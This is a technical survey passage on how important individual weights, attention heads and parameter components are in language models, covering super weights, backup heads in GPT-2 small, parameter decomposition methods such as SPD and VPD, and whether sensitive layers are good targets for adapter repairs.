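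## Language models: one indispensable weight and heads with backups

HYDRA's scores are of little use for judging any one weight, because another weight can often take its place. In large language models, however, a few weights out of billions have no such substitute, and setting just one of them to zero can stop the model from writing coherent text. These models also contain parts that look unimportant when removed one at a time, because other parts take over their work. The experiments on both measure output quality on ordinary text after a part is removed. They use no adversarial examples, so they test stability to changes in the network, not resistance to attacks on the input.

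A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its output to those numbers, so all later layers receive it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small fully connected network, which processes each token separately. The last weight matrix in that network is called the down-projection.

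The usual measure of quality is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

### The super weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed a single weight, which they call the super weight, from Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. For comparison, they kept that weight and instead removed the 7,000 other weights with the largest absolute values, some of them larger than the super weight.

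| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, its activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Removing the one weight lowered accuracy by 35 points, compared with less than one point for removing the 7,000. Yu and colleagues describe the damaged model as guessing, which is true of some tasks but not all. On LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. On ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, it fell from 75.3% to 39.6%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

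Finding the weight takes one prompt and one forward pass. For token i, the down-projection computes output channel j as a sum over its input channels:

$$Y_{ij}=\sum_k X_{ik}W_{jk}$$

If one input and the weight attached to it are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum, and Yᵢⱼ ≈ XᵢₖWⱼₖ. Yu and colleagues therefore look for a layer where the down-projection has a spike in both its inputs and its outputs. The input spike's channel is k, and the output spike's channel is j. In Llama-7B, both spikes are in layer 2, at input channel 7003 and output channel 3968, so the weight is in row 3968, column 7003. They set that weight to zero and repeat the search until no very large activations remain.

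This also explains why a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. A weight of 2 with an input of 100 contributes 200 to the output, while a weight of 5 with an input of 0.1 contributes 0.5. Since Xᵢₖ is the derivative of Yᵢⱼ with respect to Wⱼₖ, the search in effect looks for a large product of weight and derivative. Rescaling the units changes the size of a weight but not this product.

### From one weight to the whole model

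Yu and colleagues call the output spike the super activation. It stays at the same position and almost the same size through all the later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks the spike by 75%, and the model then shifts probability towards very common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

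Yu and colleagues tested how much of the damage comes from the lost activation by removing the weight and manually restoring the activation where it first appears. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. However, it reversed only about 10% of the rise in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The loss was 1.74 for the intact model, 7.10 without the weight and 6.58 with the activation restored.

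Even the 42% may be too high. On two of the seven tasks, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the paper reports the same accuracy, to two decimal places, for the restored and intact models, which could be a copying error. On the other five, restoring the activation recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy. The super weight also affects channel 3968 for every other token, and restoring one activation doesn't repair that.

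Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3. Some factors above 1 improved accuracy slightly. Accuracy is therefore nearly flat around the trained value, and its slope there does not predict the collapse when the weights are set to zero.

The finding helps when rounding a model's numbers to save memory. One extreme value stretches the range that the rounded values have to cover, so the others lose precision. Yu and colleagues set the super activation aside, rounded everything else to 8 bits and then restored the super activation. This gave Llama-7B a perplexity of 5.74, compared with 5.83 for plain rounding and 5.71 for SmoothQuant, which rescales every channel.

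### Replications and exceptions

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removals on five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
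| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

The collapse is real, but only the Mistral result concerns a single weight. In the other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed several weights at once, so it is unclear whether each is indispensable or they partly back one another up. The apparent damage also depends heavily on the measure. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet it still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, because a multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities of the listed options.

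Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest down-projection weights in five more models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and found no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But they picked these weights by size, and the test with 7,000 large weights had already shown that size does not identify super weights. It is still unknown whether a search for spikes would find super weights in these models.

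Yu and colleagues list a super weight in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, a model with 32 layers, which contradicts their claim that super weights always lie in an early layer. Their reliance on a single prompt is better supported, at least for OLMo-1B. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through that model, and the same nine positions produced the largest spikes every time. The published list has only two super weights for this model, so some positions spike on every input even though no one has shown that the model needs them.

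Tests on mixture-of-experts models, the type Mixtral 8x7B belongs to, had already raised that problem. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports spikes in every such model tested, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when the suspected weights were set to zero. Its super weights lie in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as critical. Some spikes appeared only with Yu and colleagues' demonstration prompt and disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts. One forward pass can therefore suggest candidate weights, but confirming that a model depends on them requires removing them.

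Wesel suggests that most of these models avoid this because their training penalises sending too many tokens to one expert. Qwen3-MoE applies that penalty more loosely, which lets its experts specialise. He did not test this explanation because that would require expensive training runs.

### What makes the weight indispensable

The super activation hardly varies with the prompt, so it can't carry much information about the text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes such activations as substitutes for biases in the attention layers, and says they do not form in models built with trainable biases. These activations are closely linked to attention sinks, the tendency of many models to direct a large share of attention to the first token, whatever that token is. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, removing what the first layer's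 fully connected network adds to the first token eliminated the sinks.

On this account, the super weight supplies a constant that later layers have learned to depend on. Its high score reflects this dependence and does not show that the weight stores knowledge. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether a model needs such activations at all, and cites evidence on both sides.

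It is also debatable whether one weight is solely responsible. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) traces unusually large activations to a leading singular vector, the input direction that a matrix amplifies most. Such a direction generally involves many weights.

A weight can be indispensable and still be a poor choice for retraining. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.65% to about 25%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights instead raised it to 64.18%, though they ran this comparison only once. They call the largest weights super weights, but nearly all of them must have been ordinary large weights, since Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model. Training high-scoring weights can also help. Wang and colleagues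 made a vision transformer more robust by training only the 5% of weights with the highest gradient scores, a far larger group than the one trained in OLMo-1B.

### Heads that take over from one another

In the second case, removing attention heads one at a time makes them look less important than they are. These heads are the units that make up the attention part of a layer. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current token's list of numbers. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 heads.

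Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how this model handles indirect objects. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". The answer margin, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", averages 2.57 in the intact model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already identified what each of the heads involved does. Three primary heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its logit. Eight backup heads can do the same but contribute little until the primary heads are removed.

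Gong and colleagues removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, first singly and then together. The figures are reductions in the answer margin.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone has an effect of about 0.3, which makes both look minor. Removing both has an effect of 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the eleven single effects. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the total.

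Gong and colleagues report that the joint effect for a random set of the same size was roughly the sum of the individual effects, although they give no figure. Eleven heads drawn at random from 144 will mostly have unrelated functions, so a researcher who tests independence only on random groups could conclude that individual scores add up, even though they are far from additive for heads that share a task.

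Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the answer margin.

| | Intact model | Primary heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Answer margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The eight known backup heads make up for 1.11 of the 2.52 that the primary heads had supplied. The other 133 heads make up for another 1.16, partly because together they had been lowering the margin and no longer do. The known backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation.

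Self-repair of this kind was already known. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to layer normalisation in 2024.

### Scoring a head after others have gone

Conditional co-ablation measures each head twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set S of primary heads removed. Let z be the logits of the intact model and let a subscript list the heads removed. The two effects of removing head u are

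$$\delta_u = z - z_{u},\qquad \delta_{u\mid S}=z_{S}-z_{S,u}$$

The score is the growth in the size of this effect:

$$c_u(S)=\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u\mid S})-\mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

The size 𝓔 is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over the prompts. A change that raises every logit by the same amount has a size of zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

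Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. If removing a head lowers the logit for "Mary" by 1 and leaves the logit for "John" unchanged, the removal has a size of 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 0.16. Removing a backup head might lower the "Mary" logit by 0.1 while the primary heads work and by 1 once they are gone, which gives the backup head a score of 0.16 − 0.0016, or about 0.158. A head whose removal lowers the logit by 1 in both cases is important, but its score is 0 because it takes over none of the primary heads' work.

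The difference between the two effects, δ_{u|S} − δ_u, is exactly the sum of all interactions between head u and one or more heads in S. The method obtains this sum without measuring each interaction separately. Scoring the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small takes 283 evaluations in addition to that of the intact model, about six seconds on one graphics processor. A Shapley value also accounts for combinations of heads, but it averages over all of them and would not show which heads back up these particular three.

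To test the ranking, Gong and colleagues calculated the probability that a known backup scores higher than another candidate head, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.603 for single removals, 0.665 for the best gradient-based score from the intact model and 0.941 for conditional co-ablation. Two other scores from the intact model did about as well as conditional co-ablation. One measures how closely the size of a head's output tracks that of the primary heads' outputs (0.93), and the other measures how strongly a head attends to the correct name (0.96). The top eight heads from conditional co-ablation included only four of the eight known backups. The other four heads in the top eight may include undocumented backups. But the score ignores the direction of an effect, so a head that increasingly favours the wrong name could also rank high.

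### What the method needs to know in advance

The researcher has to supply the set S, and removing heads one at a time helps little in choosing it, because removing any one of the three primary heads lowers the margin by only about 0.1. Gong and colleagues relied on an existing map of the circuit. They also found the same three heads without removing any, by looking for heads that attend to the correct name, copy it and contribute strongly to the answer. This method requires knowing in some detail how the task works.

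An incomplete set of heads does little harm, because one correct primary head was enough to reach 0.94. With wrong sets of three heads, matched to the correct three in depth and in the damage they caused, the figure averaged 0.40, which is below chance. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74.

The selected heads may play a different role from the known backups even when agreement with them is high. Gong and colleagues compared removing the primary heads and the top eight from their ranking with removing the primaries and the known backups. The answer margins differed by 0.99 on average, a modest improvement over the difference of 1.24 when eight random heads replaced the selected ones.

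Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker still. Across four mechanisms in GPT-2 small, the correlation between a head's score and the amount of repair it carried averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in 11 of 12 tests. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used the score to pick ten heads to remove along with four primary ones. Removing the selected heads did more damage than removing random heads in every model. It did more damage than removing the heads with the largest single effects in only five models, and in one of those the margin was negligible. Backups are known for only one task in one small model, so no one can yet check the method's accuracy elsewhere.

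### Using conditional removal for robustness

A super weight would get a very high robustness score without having any special role in resisting attacks. Removing it makes the model produce gibberish on ordinary text, and such a model will also fail on attacked text, so the robust loss would rise along with the clean loss. Subtracting clean accuracy from the attack's success rate, as Ghorbani and Zou do, is one way to separate a role in resisting attacks from general importance.

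The backup heads are a real example of the redundancy that gives duplicate kernels misleadingly low scores. To look for redundant defences against an attack, one can use the conditional score with the change in robust loss R in place of the change in logits:

$$\big[R(\theta_{-S,-u})-R(\theta_{-S})\big]-\big[R(\theta_{-u})-R(\theta)\big]$$

The subscripts list the removed parts. This is the interaction between u and the whole group S. Each of the four networks needs its own attack to avoid outdated adversarial examples.

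If two identical kernels, A and B, together prevent a rise of 1 in the robust loss, B scores 0 in the intact network and 1 once A is removed, so the method finds B. In the small MNIST network with 96 kernels, testing every other kernel with A removed takes 192 attacked evaluations, far fewer than testing all 4,560 pairs. But if there is a third identical copy, B still scores 0 after A is removed, and the method finds no remaining copy until S contains two of the three.

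## Scoring components of the weights instead of single weights

The architecture defines a network's weights, kernels, heads and layers, but what the network learns need not divide along the same boundaries. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, and each weight involved may also help to store other facts. Removing one weight would then slightly damage several computations without eliminating any of them. Braun and colleagues therefore look for a direction in weight space, which is a list with one number for every weight in the network. Subtracting the right list for a fact from the weights should change the output only on inputs that require that fact.

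### Four weights, one component

A matrix of rank one is a column multiplied by a row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has four non-zero weights but performs one operation. It computes 3x₁ + x₂ and sends the result to the two outputs in the ratio 1 to 2. For the input (1, −3), the sum is 0, so removing the matrix would not change the network's output.

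| Weights removed | Output for (1, −3) |
|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) |
| The 3 | (−3, 0) |
| The 1 | (3, 0) |
| The 6 | (0, −6) |
| The 2 | (0, 6) |
| All four | (0, 0) |

Removing one weight at a time makes all four look important on an input that needs none of them.

A weight can also serve two computations. Suppose the matrix gains a second component, which computes x₁ − 3x₂ and sends the result to the first output only:

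$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\6&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The 4 in the top left corner is now the sum of 3 from one component and 1 from the other, so any score for that weight mixes the two. The input (3, 1) uses only the original component, and (1, −3) uses only the new one.

One could also split this matrix into its two rows or its two columns, which add up to the whole too. The best split is the one that needs the fewest components per input, so the choice depends on the data as well as on the weights. If half the inputs are (3, 1) and half are (1, −3), the split above needs one component per input, the split by rows needs 1.5 on average and the split by columns needs two. If the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the split by columns needs only one and the split above needs two.

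### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), finds the components by training. It starts with lists P₁ to P_C, each as long as the network's full list of weights θ, and adjusts them to lower three losses:

- Faithfulness is the squared difference between θ and the sum of all the components.
- Minimality is the difference between the original output and the output of a network built from only a few components.
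- Simplicity is a penalty on the singular values of each active component's matrices, which favours low rank and few layers.

For the minimality loss, APD has to choose which components to keep for each input. Testing every combination would take far too many forward passes, so it estimates each component's contribution from gradients. For one output f, the estimate is

$$A_c(x)=\sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}$$

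This applies the weight-times-gradient score to a whole component. The score is exact in the 2 × 2 example because the output is linear in the weights. For the input (1, −3), the contributions to the first output are 0 and 10, so APD would keep the new component. In a deep network, the score is a first-order estimate. APD keeps the components with the highest attributions, up to a fixed total for each batch of inputs, and trains them to reproduce the original output.

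Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose components they believed they knew. One network compresses five numbers, most of them usually zero, into two dimensions and then restores them. Each number uses one column of a 2 × 5 matrix, so the five columns are the expected components. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could find at most two components, but APD found all five. The components APD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, although they were about 11% too short.

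Another network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so some neurons must help compute more than one function. APD found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues removed half of all the components, the error rose only slightly if they kept the components for the active inputs, but a great deal if those were among the ones removed. Some components also computed part of a second function.

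### Random joint ablation

In APD, every component takes as much memory as the whole network, the user has to guess the number of active components in advance, and the gradient estimates can be wrong. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses all three problems.

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, which can later be grouped into full components. A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store, while a full matrix of that size takes about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

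SPD also replaces the attributions with a learned importance value g between 0 and 1. A very small network for each subcomponent predicts g from the input. Training then multiplies every subcomponent by a random mask:

$$m_c = g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\ \text{uniform between 0 and 1}$$

A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays intact, one with g = 0.95 can lose up to 5%, and one with g = 0 can be absent, fully present or anything in between. All the masks apply in the same forward pass, and the loss measures how far the output moves from the original. A penalty pulls every g towards zero, so g stays high only if randomly removing the subcomponent changes the output.

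The joint masks can detect redundancy that single removals miss. For example, the duplicate kernels A and B both score 0 because the next layer uses whichever signal is stronger. If SPD gave both g = 0, the stronger of the two random masks would average 2/3, so the signal would be a third too weak on average. Training can fix this with the least total importance by raising one importance value to 1 and leaving the other at 0. Even a test of every pair would miss the redundancy among three identical kernels, but with all three at g = 0 the strongest mask would average 3/4, so raising one importance value would again reduce the error.

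If training protects A, removing A alone would still do no harm, because B would take over. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a network can repair itself in this way, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. Their importance values therefore describe a set of subcomponents sufficient for an input, and don't predict the effect of removing one of them.

On the toy networks, SPD matched the known columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 3%. It also decomposed a version with an extra identity matrix in the middle, which APD could not do. APD had split the output matrix of the network with 100 functions into about 100 components, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that always act together as one component. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a badly chosen number of active components. But they had been unsure beforehand which result to expect, so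 they had no known mechanism to check either one against.

### Combinations that random masks miss

Random masks can miss any given combination of subcomponents. If the output fails only when 20 particular subcomponents are all more than half removed, about one random mask in a million will reveal the failure.

Many tiny effects can also add up. Suppose 10,000 subcomponents have g = 0, and half of them add 0.001 to an output while the other half subtract 0.001. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.03 because the effects nearly cancel, but removing only the subcomponents that subtract shifts it by 5.

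In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained with random masks alone and could still find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random output. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the worst masks by running PGD on the values r instead of the pixels. The attack changes only the weights, not the text.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete resistance to this search. The 10,000 tiny effects might come from circuits that are idle on the current input and whose interference normally cancels out. An unrestricted search could exploit that noise and make every idle circuit look important. VPD therefore has to use the same masks for all the texts in a batch, which favours flaws that affect many inputs. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough, and suggest judging it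 by the ablations someone plans to make.

They also doubt the subnetworks that other researchers find by learning a mask, because such a mask is tested only with all the excluded parts switched off. This matters when a mask is used to identify what the original network uses, but not when HYDRA's masks are used for pruning, since the excluded weights then stay at zero.

### From toy networks to language models

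*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer that completes repeated sequences. It also applied SPD to part of GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant's sport and one about Tiger Woods's. The paper warns that with so little data, training can fill the unused components with new computation that the original model never performed.

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers and back, so the decomposition covers about 28 million parameters. It has 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 are ever important and an average of 205 are important at each position in the text.

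| Version of the model | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the subcomponents marked as important leave out much of what the model learned.

The worst-case masks did far more damage. The next table gives the KL divergence from the original predictions, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

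| Steps in the search for the worst masks | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore severely damage the output. Bushnaq and colleagues expect better search methods to make the decomposition considerably more resistant to this.

The decomposition supports the argument for scoring subcomponents. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix, which helps determine which tokens each position attends to, has weight in all six attention heads. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent changed average attention very little. Scoring each head separately would have split this computation among several heads.

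By September 2026, researchers had applied such methods to parts of much larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Its method, ASPD, links each component to a pattern in the model's activations and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's final output.

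To compare it with VPD, they gave a language model five passages and asked it to pick the odd one out. One component was active in four of the passages, and a different component was active in the fifth. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

They also removed components chosen for their effect on one activation pattern. On Qwen-3-8B, removing ASPD's components had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on the target as removing random ones. The figure for VPD was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

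When VPD's developers announced the method in *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models people care about. Cao and colleagues' results are evidence against that for VPD in its current form, although VPD might do better if its developers tuned the settings.

ASPD is not a straightforward replacement for scoring robustness, though. Cao and colleagues left out the ablation losses because they had mixed or negative effects in their tests. ASPD's training objective also does not require the components to add up to the original weights. Its inactive components have therefore not been trained to be removable in any combination.

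### Settings, cost and uniqueness

The results still depend on the training settings. In SPD, a penalty on importance that is too weak leaves several subcomponents active for one function, while one that is too strong splits a single component into many and pushes importance values well below 1. Bushnaq and colleagues say that SPD is much less sensitive to this penalty than APD is to its fixed number of active components. The results for networks with several hidden layers also varied with the random starting point.

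The computation required is another obstacle. VPD predicts importance with a separate transformer. Judging by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, this transformer has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. Each training step also includes several steps of searching for bad masks. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest saving computation by decomposing a model only for a narrow set of texts, but *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* found that unused components can take on new computation in that situation.

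Cao and colleagues object that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that it's impossible to tell from the weights alone which one the model uses. VPD's developers answer that joint ablation rules out most of the spurious ones. For example, a made-up decomposition could have a separate component for every training text, each reproducing the right output for that text alone. Only one component per text would be important, but the decomposition would fail joint ablation because the masks would also switch on components belonging to other texts, which would spoil the output. The developers also varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

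Runs that find the same number of subcomponents may still find different ones. When a network always uses a whole matrix at once, there may be no unique set to find. For example, one can split a 2 × 2 identity matrix along any two perpendicular directions. In the 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues accept this ambiguity because the subcomponents always act together and add up to the same matrix. A score for all of them together is then meaningful, but a score for any one of them depends on an arbitrary choice of directions.

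All these methods also assume that a network uses only a small part of itself on each input. A commenter on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted that transformers are sparse enough. According to another comment, circuits are much easier to separate if they are not active nearly all the time. Some parts of the model are active that often. The query subcomponent that directs attention to recent tokens is important on 96.7% of tokens, and its partner in the key matrix on 99.8%.

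### Components under attack

These experiments remove weights while the model processes ordinary inputs, so they don't show which components an attacker could exploit. In the 2 × 2 example, the input (1, −3) doesn't use the original component, so its importance there is 0. If an attacker raises the first number to 1.1, that component computes 3 × 1.1 − 3 = 0.3 and adds (0.3, 0.6) to the output. The output changes by (0.4, 0.6) in total, so most of the change comes from a component with no importance on the clean input.

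One could score a component for robustness by subtracting it from the weights and recording the change in robust loss. For the 67-million-parameter model, scoring each subcomponent in use would take about 10,000 attacked evaluations, compared with 28 million for single weights. These scores would still miss interactions between subcomponents. To account for these interactions, one could train the importance values on attacked inputs, keeping the joint masks and computing a new attack for each masked network.

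## Whether the most sensitive layer is the one to repair

Several of the methods described so far use scores to decide which layers to change. RiFT retrains the least critical layer, CLAT retrains the most critical ones, and selective backpropagation freezes the fragile ones. All of them assume that a layer's score predicts the effect of training that layer, but a score can describe a layer accurately without predicting that effect.

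How strongly a layer reacts to a disturbed input is distinct from whether undoing the disturbance there rescues the answer, and from whether the layer is a good place to train a correction. Suppose a typo changes a number from 1 to 2. The first layer passes the number on, the second multiplies it by 10 and the third halves it, so the typo changes their outputs by 1, 10 and 5. The second layer reacts most, but restoring the correct value at any of the three layers fixes the answer. Always subtracting 10 at the second layer also fixes it, but makes the answer wrong when there is no typo.

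### Three measures for each layer

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured all three properties in language models solving GSM8K problems that contained errors. The errors were random, unlike adversarial examples, and consisted of typos, scanning errors, changed spacing, swapped upper and lower case, speech-like substitutions and homophones. The homophones replaced 20% of words in the main comparison, and the other errors affected 5% or 10% of characters.

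Their first measure compares a layer's activity on the clean and the disturbed text. They average the layer's output over all tokens, which gives one vector h for each text, and calculate

$$D(L)=1-\cos\big(\bar h^{(L)}_{\text{clean}},\ \bar h^{(L)}_{\text{noisy}}\big)$$

This measure is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. Labiosa and colleagues call it sensitivity, but it describes the response to a changed input, not to a changed parameter, so "divergence" is a less ambiguous name.

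The second measure, causality, uses activation patching. The model processes the disturbed text, but at one layer the researchers replace its activity with the activity from the clean text. The score is the share of problems the model now solves, out of those it solved from the clean text but failed from the disturbed text. As a check, they also patch every layer at once, which should correct nearly all the failures. They treat a model's patching results as confirmed only if this corrects at least 80%.

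The repair method uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. The adapters are placed in the attention parts of about five neighbouring layers and trained on disturbed problems with correct solutions. The change in accuracy on disturbed problems is then recorded.

### How far the measures disagree

The study covers five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. In Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B, divergence starts large, and 21% to 60% of it is gone by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, divergence grows with depth and hardly any of it disappears, except with homophones.

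The build-up is stronger in larger models. Labiosa and colleagues divided the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers by that in the shallowest third. For Qwen2.5, the ratio was 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion. For Llama, it rose from 2.08 at 1 billion to 5.29 at 8 billion. They did not test adapters across these sizes, so it is unknown whether the best place for a repair also shifts with model size.

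A model can diverge more than another and still make fewer errors. On three further kinds of typo, Llama-3's final-layer divergence was four to five times that of Phi-3.5, but Llama-3 solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved from clean text, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi-3.5.

The table gives rank correlations across layers. A correlation is 1 if two measures put the layers in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

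| Model | Failures rescued by patching all layers | Divergence and patching | Divergence and adapter gain | Patching and adapter gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.88 | −0.55 | +0.48 |
| Llama-3 | 90% | −0.72 | +0.63 | −0.64 |
| Mistral | At most 65% | −0.75 | +0.69 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | +0.03 | +0.41 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-2 | 60% | +0.39 | +0.09 | +0.74 |

Only Phi-3.5 and Llama-3 passed the 80% check. In both, patching helped least in the layers that diverged most. The correlations with adapter gain are much less certain. In Phi-3.5, the correlation between patching and adapter gain has a 95% confidence interval of −0.84 to +0.91, and the estimate has the opposite sign in Llama-3.

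Even the strong correlations rest on little independent evidence. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that the researchers estimate each model supplies only three to five independent observations. Any measure that rises with depth will also correlate negatively with any measure that falls, and the effect of patching tends to fall with depth because of how the method works. As a model writes its solution, every layer draws on its own stored activity for the problem text. Patching an early layer cleans the stored activity of almost every layer, while patching a late one leaves most of it disturbed.

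The result for Phi-3.5 is also puzzling. Labiosa and colleagues say that divergence and recovery through patching are both high in the model's early layers, which would normally produce a positive correlation.

### Adapters that did more harm than good

The next table shows the change in accuracy on disturbed problems for each group of layers, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs. For Qwen2.5, the third, fifth and sixth columns cover layers 8–11, 20–23 and 24–27.

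| Model | 0–4 | 5–9 | 10–14 | 15–19 | 20–24 | 27–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −5.3 | −3.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −7.8 | −3.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3 | −2.5 | −6.4 | – | −2.7 | +0.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues excluded the other two models from their conclusion. No adapter had much effect on Gemma-2. Mistral lost accuracy whichever group of layers they trained, but the loss disappeared in the one group they retrained at a lower learning rate.

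In all three models, the most damaging adapters were in layers 8 to 14, mostly beyond the layers where patching works best. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, where adapters lowered performance by about 1 point, while the worst adapters were in layers 10 to 14. In Llama-3, layers 5 to 9 looked worst until the researchers repeated the experiment with layers 10 to 14 included, and adapters there lowered performance by 12.2 points. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that the layers picked out by the diagnostic measures are the most damaging places for an adapter.

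Divergence supports their conclusion even less. In Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, the deep layers have the highest divergence, which makes them the most sensitive by this measure, but they were also the safest to change, and adapters did best there.

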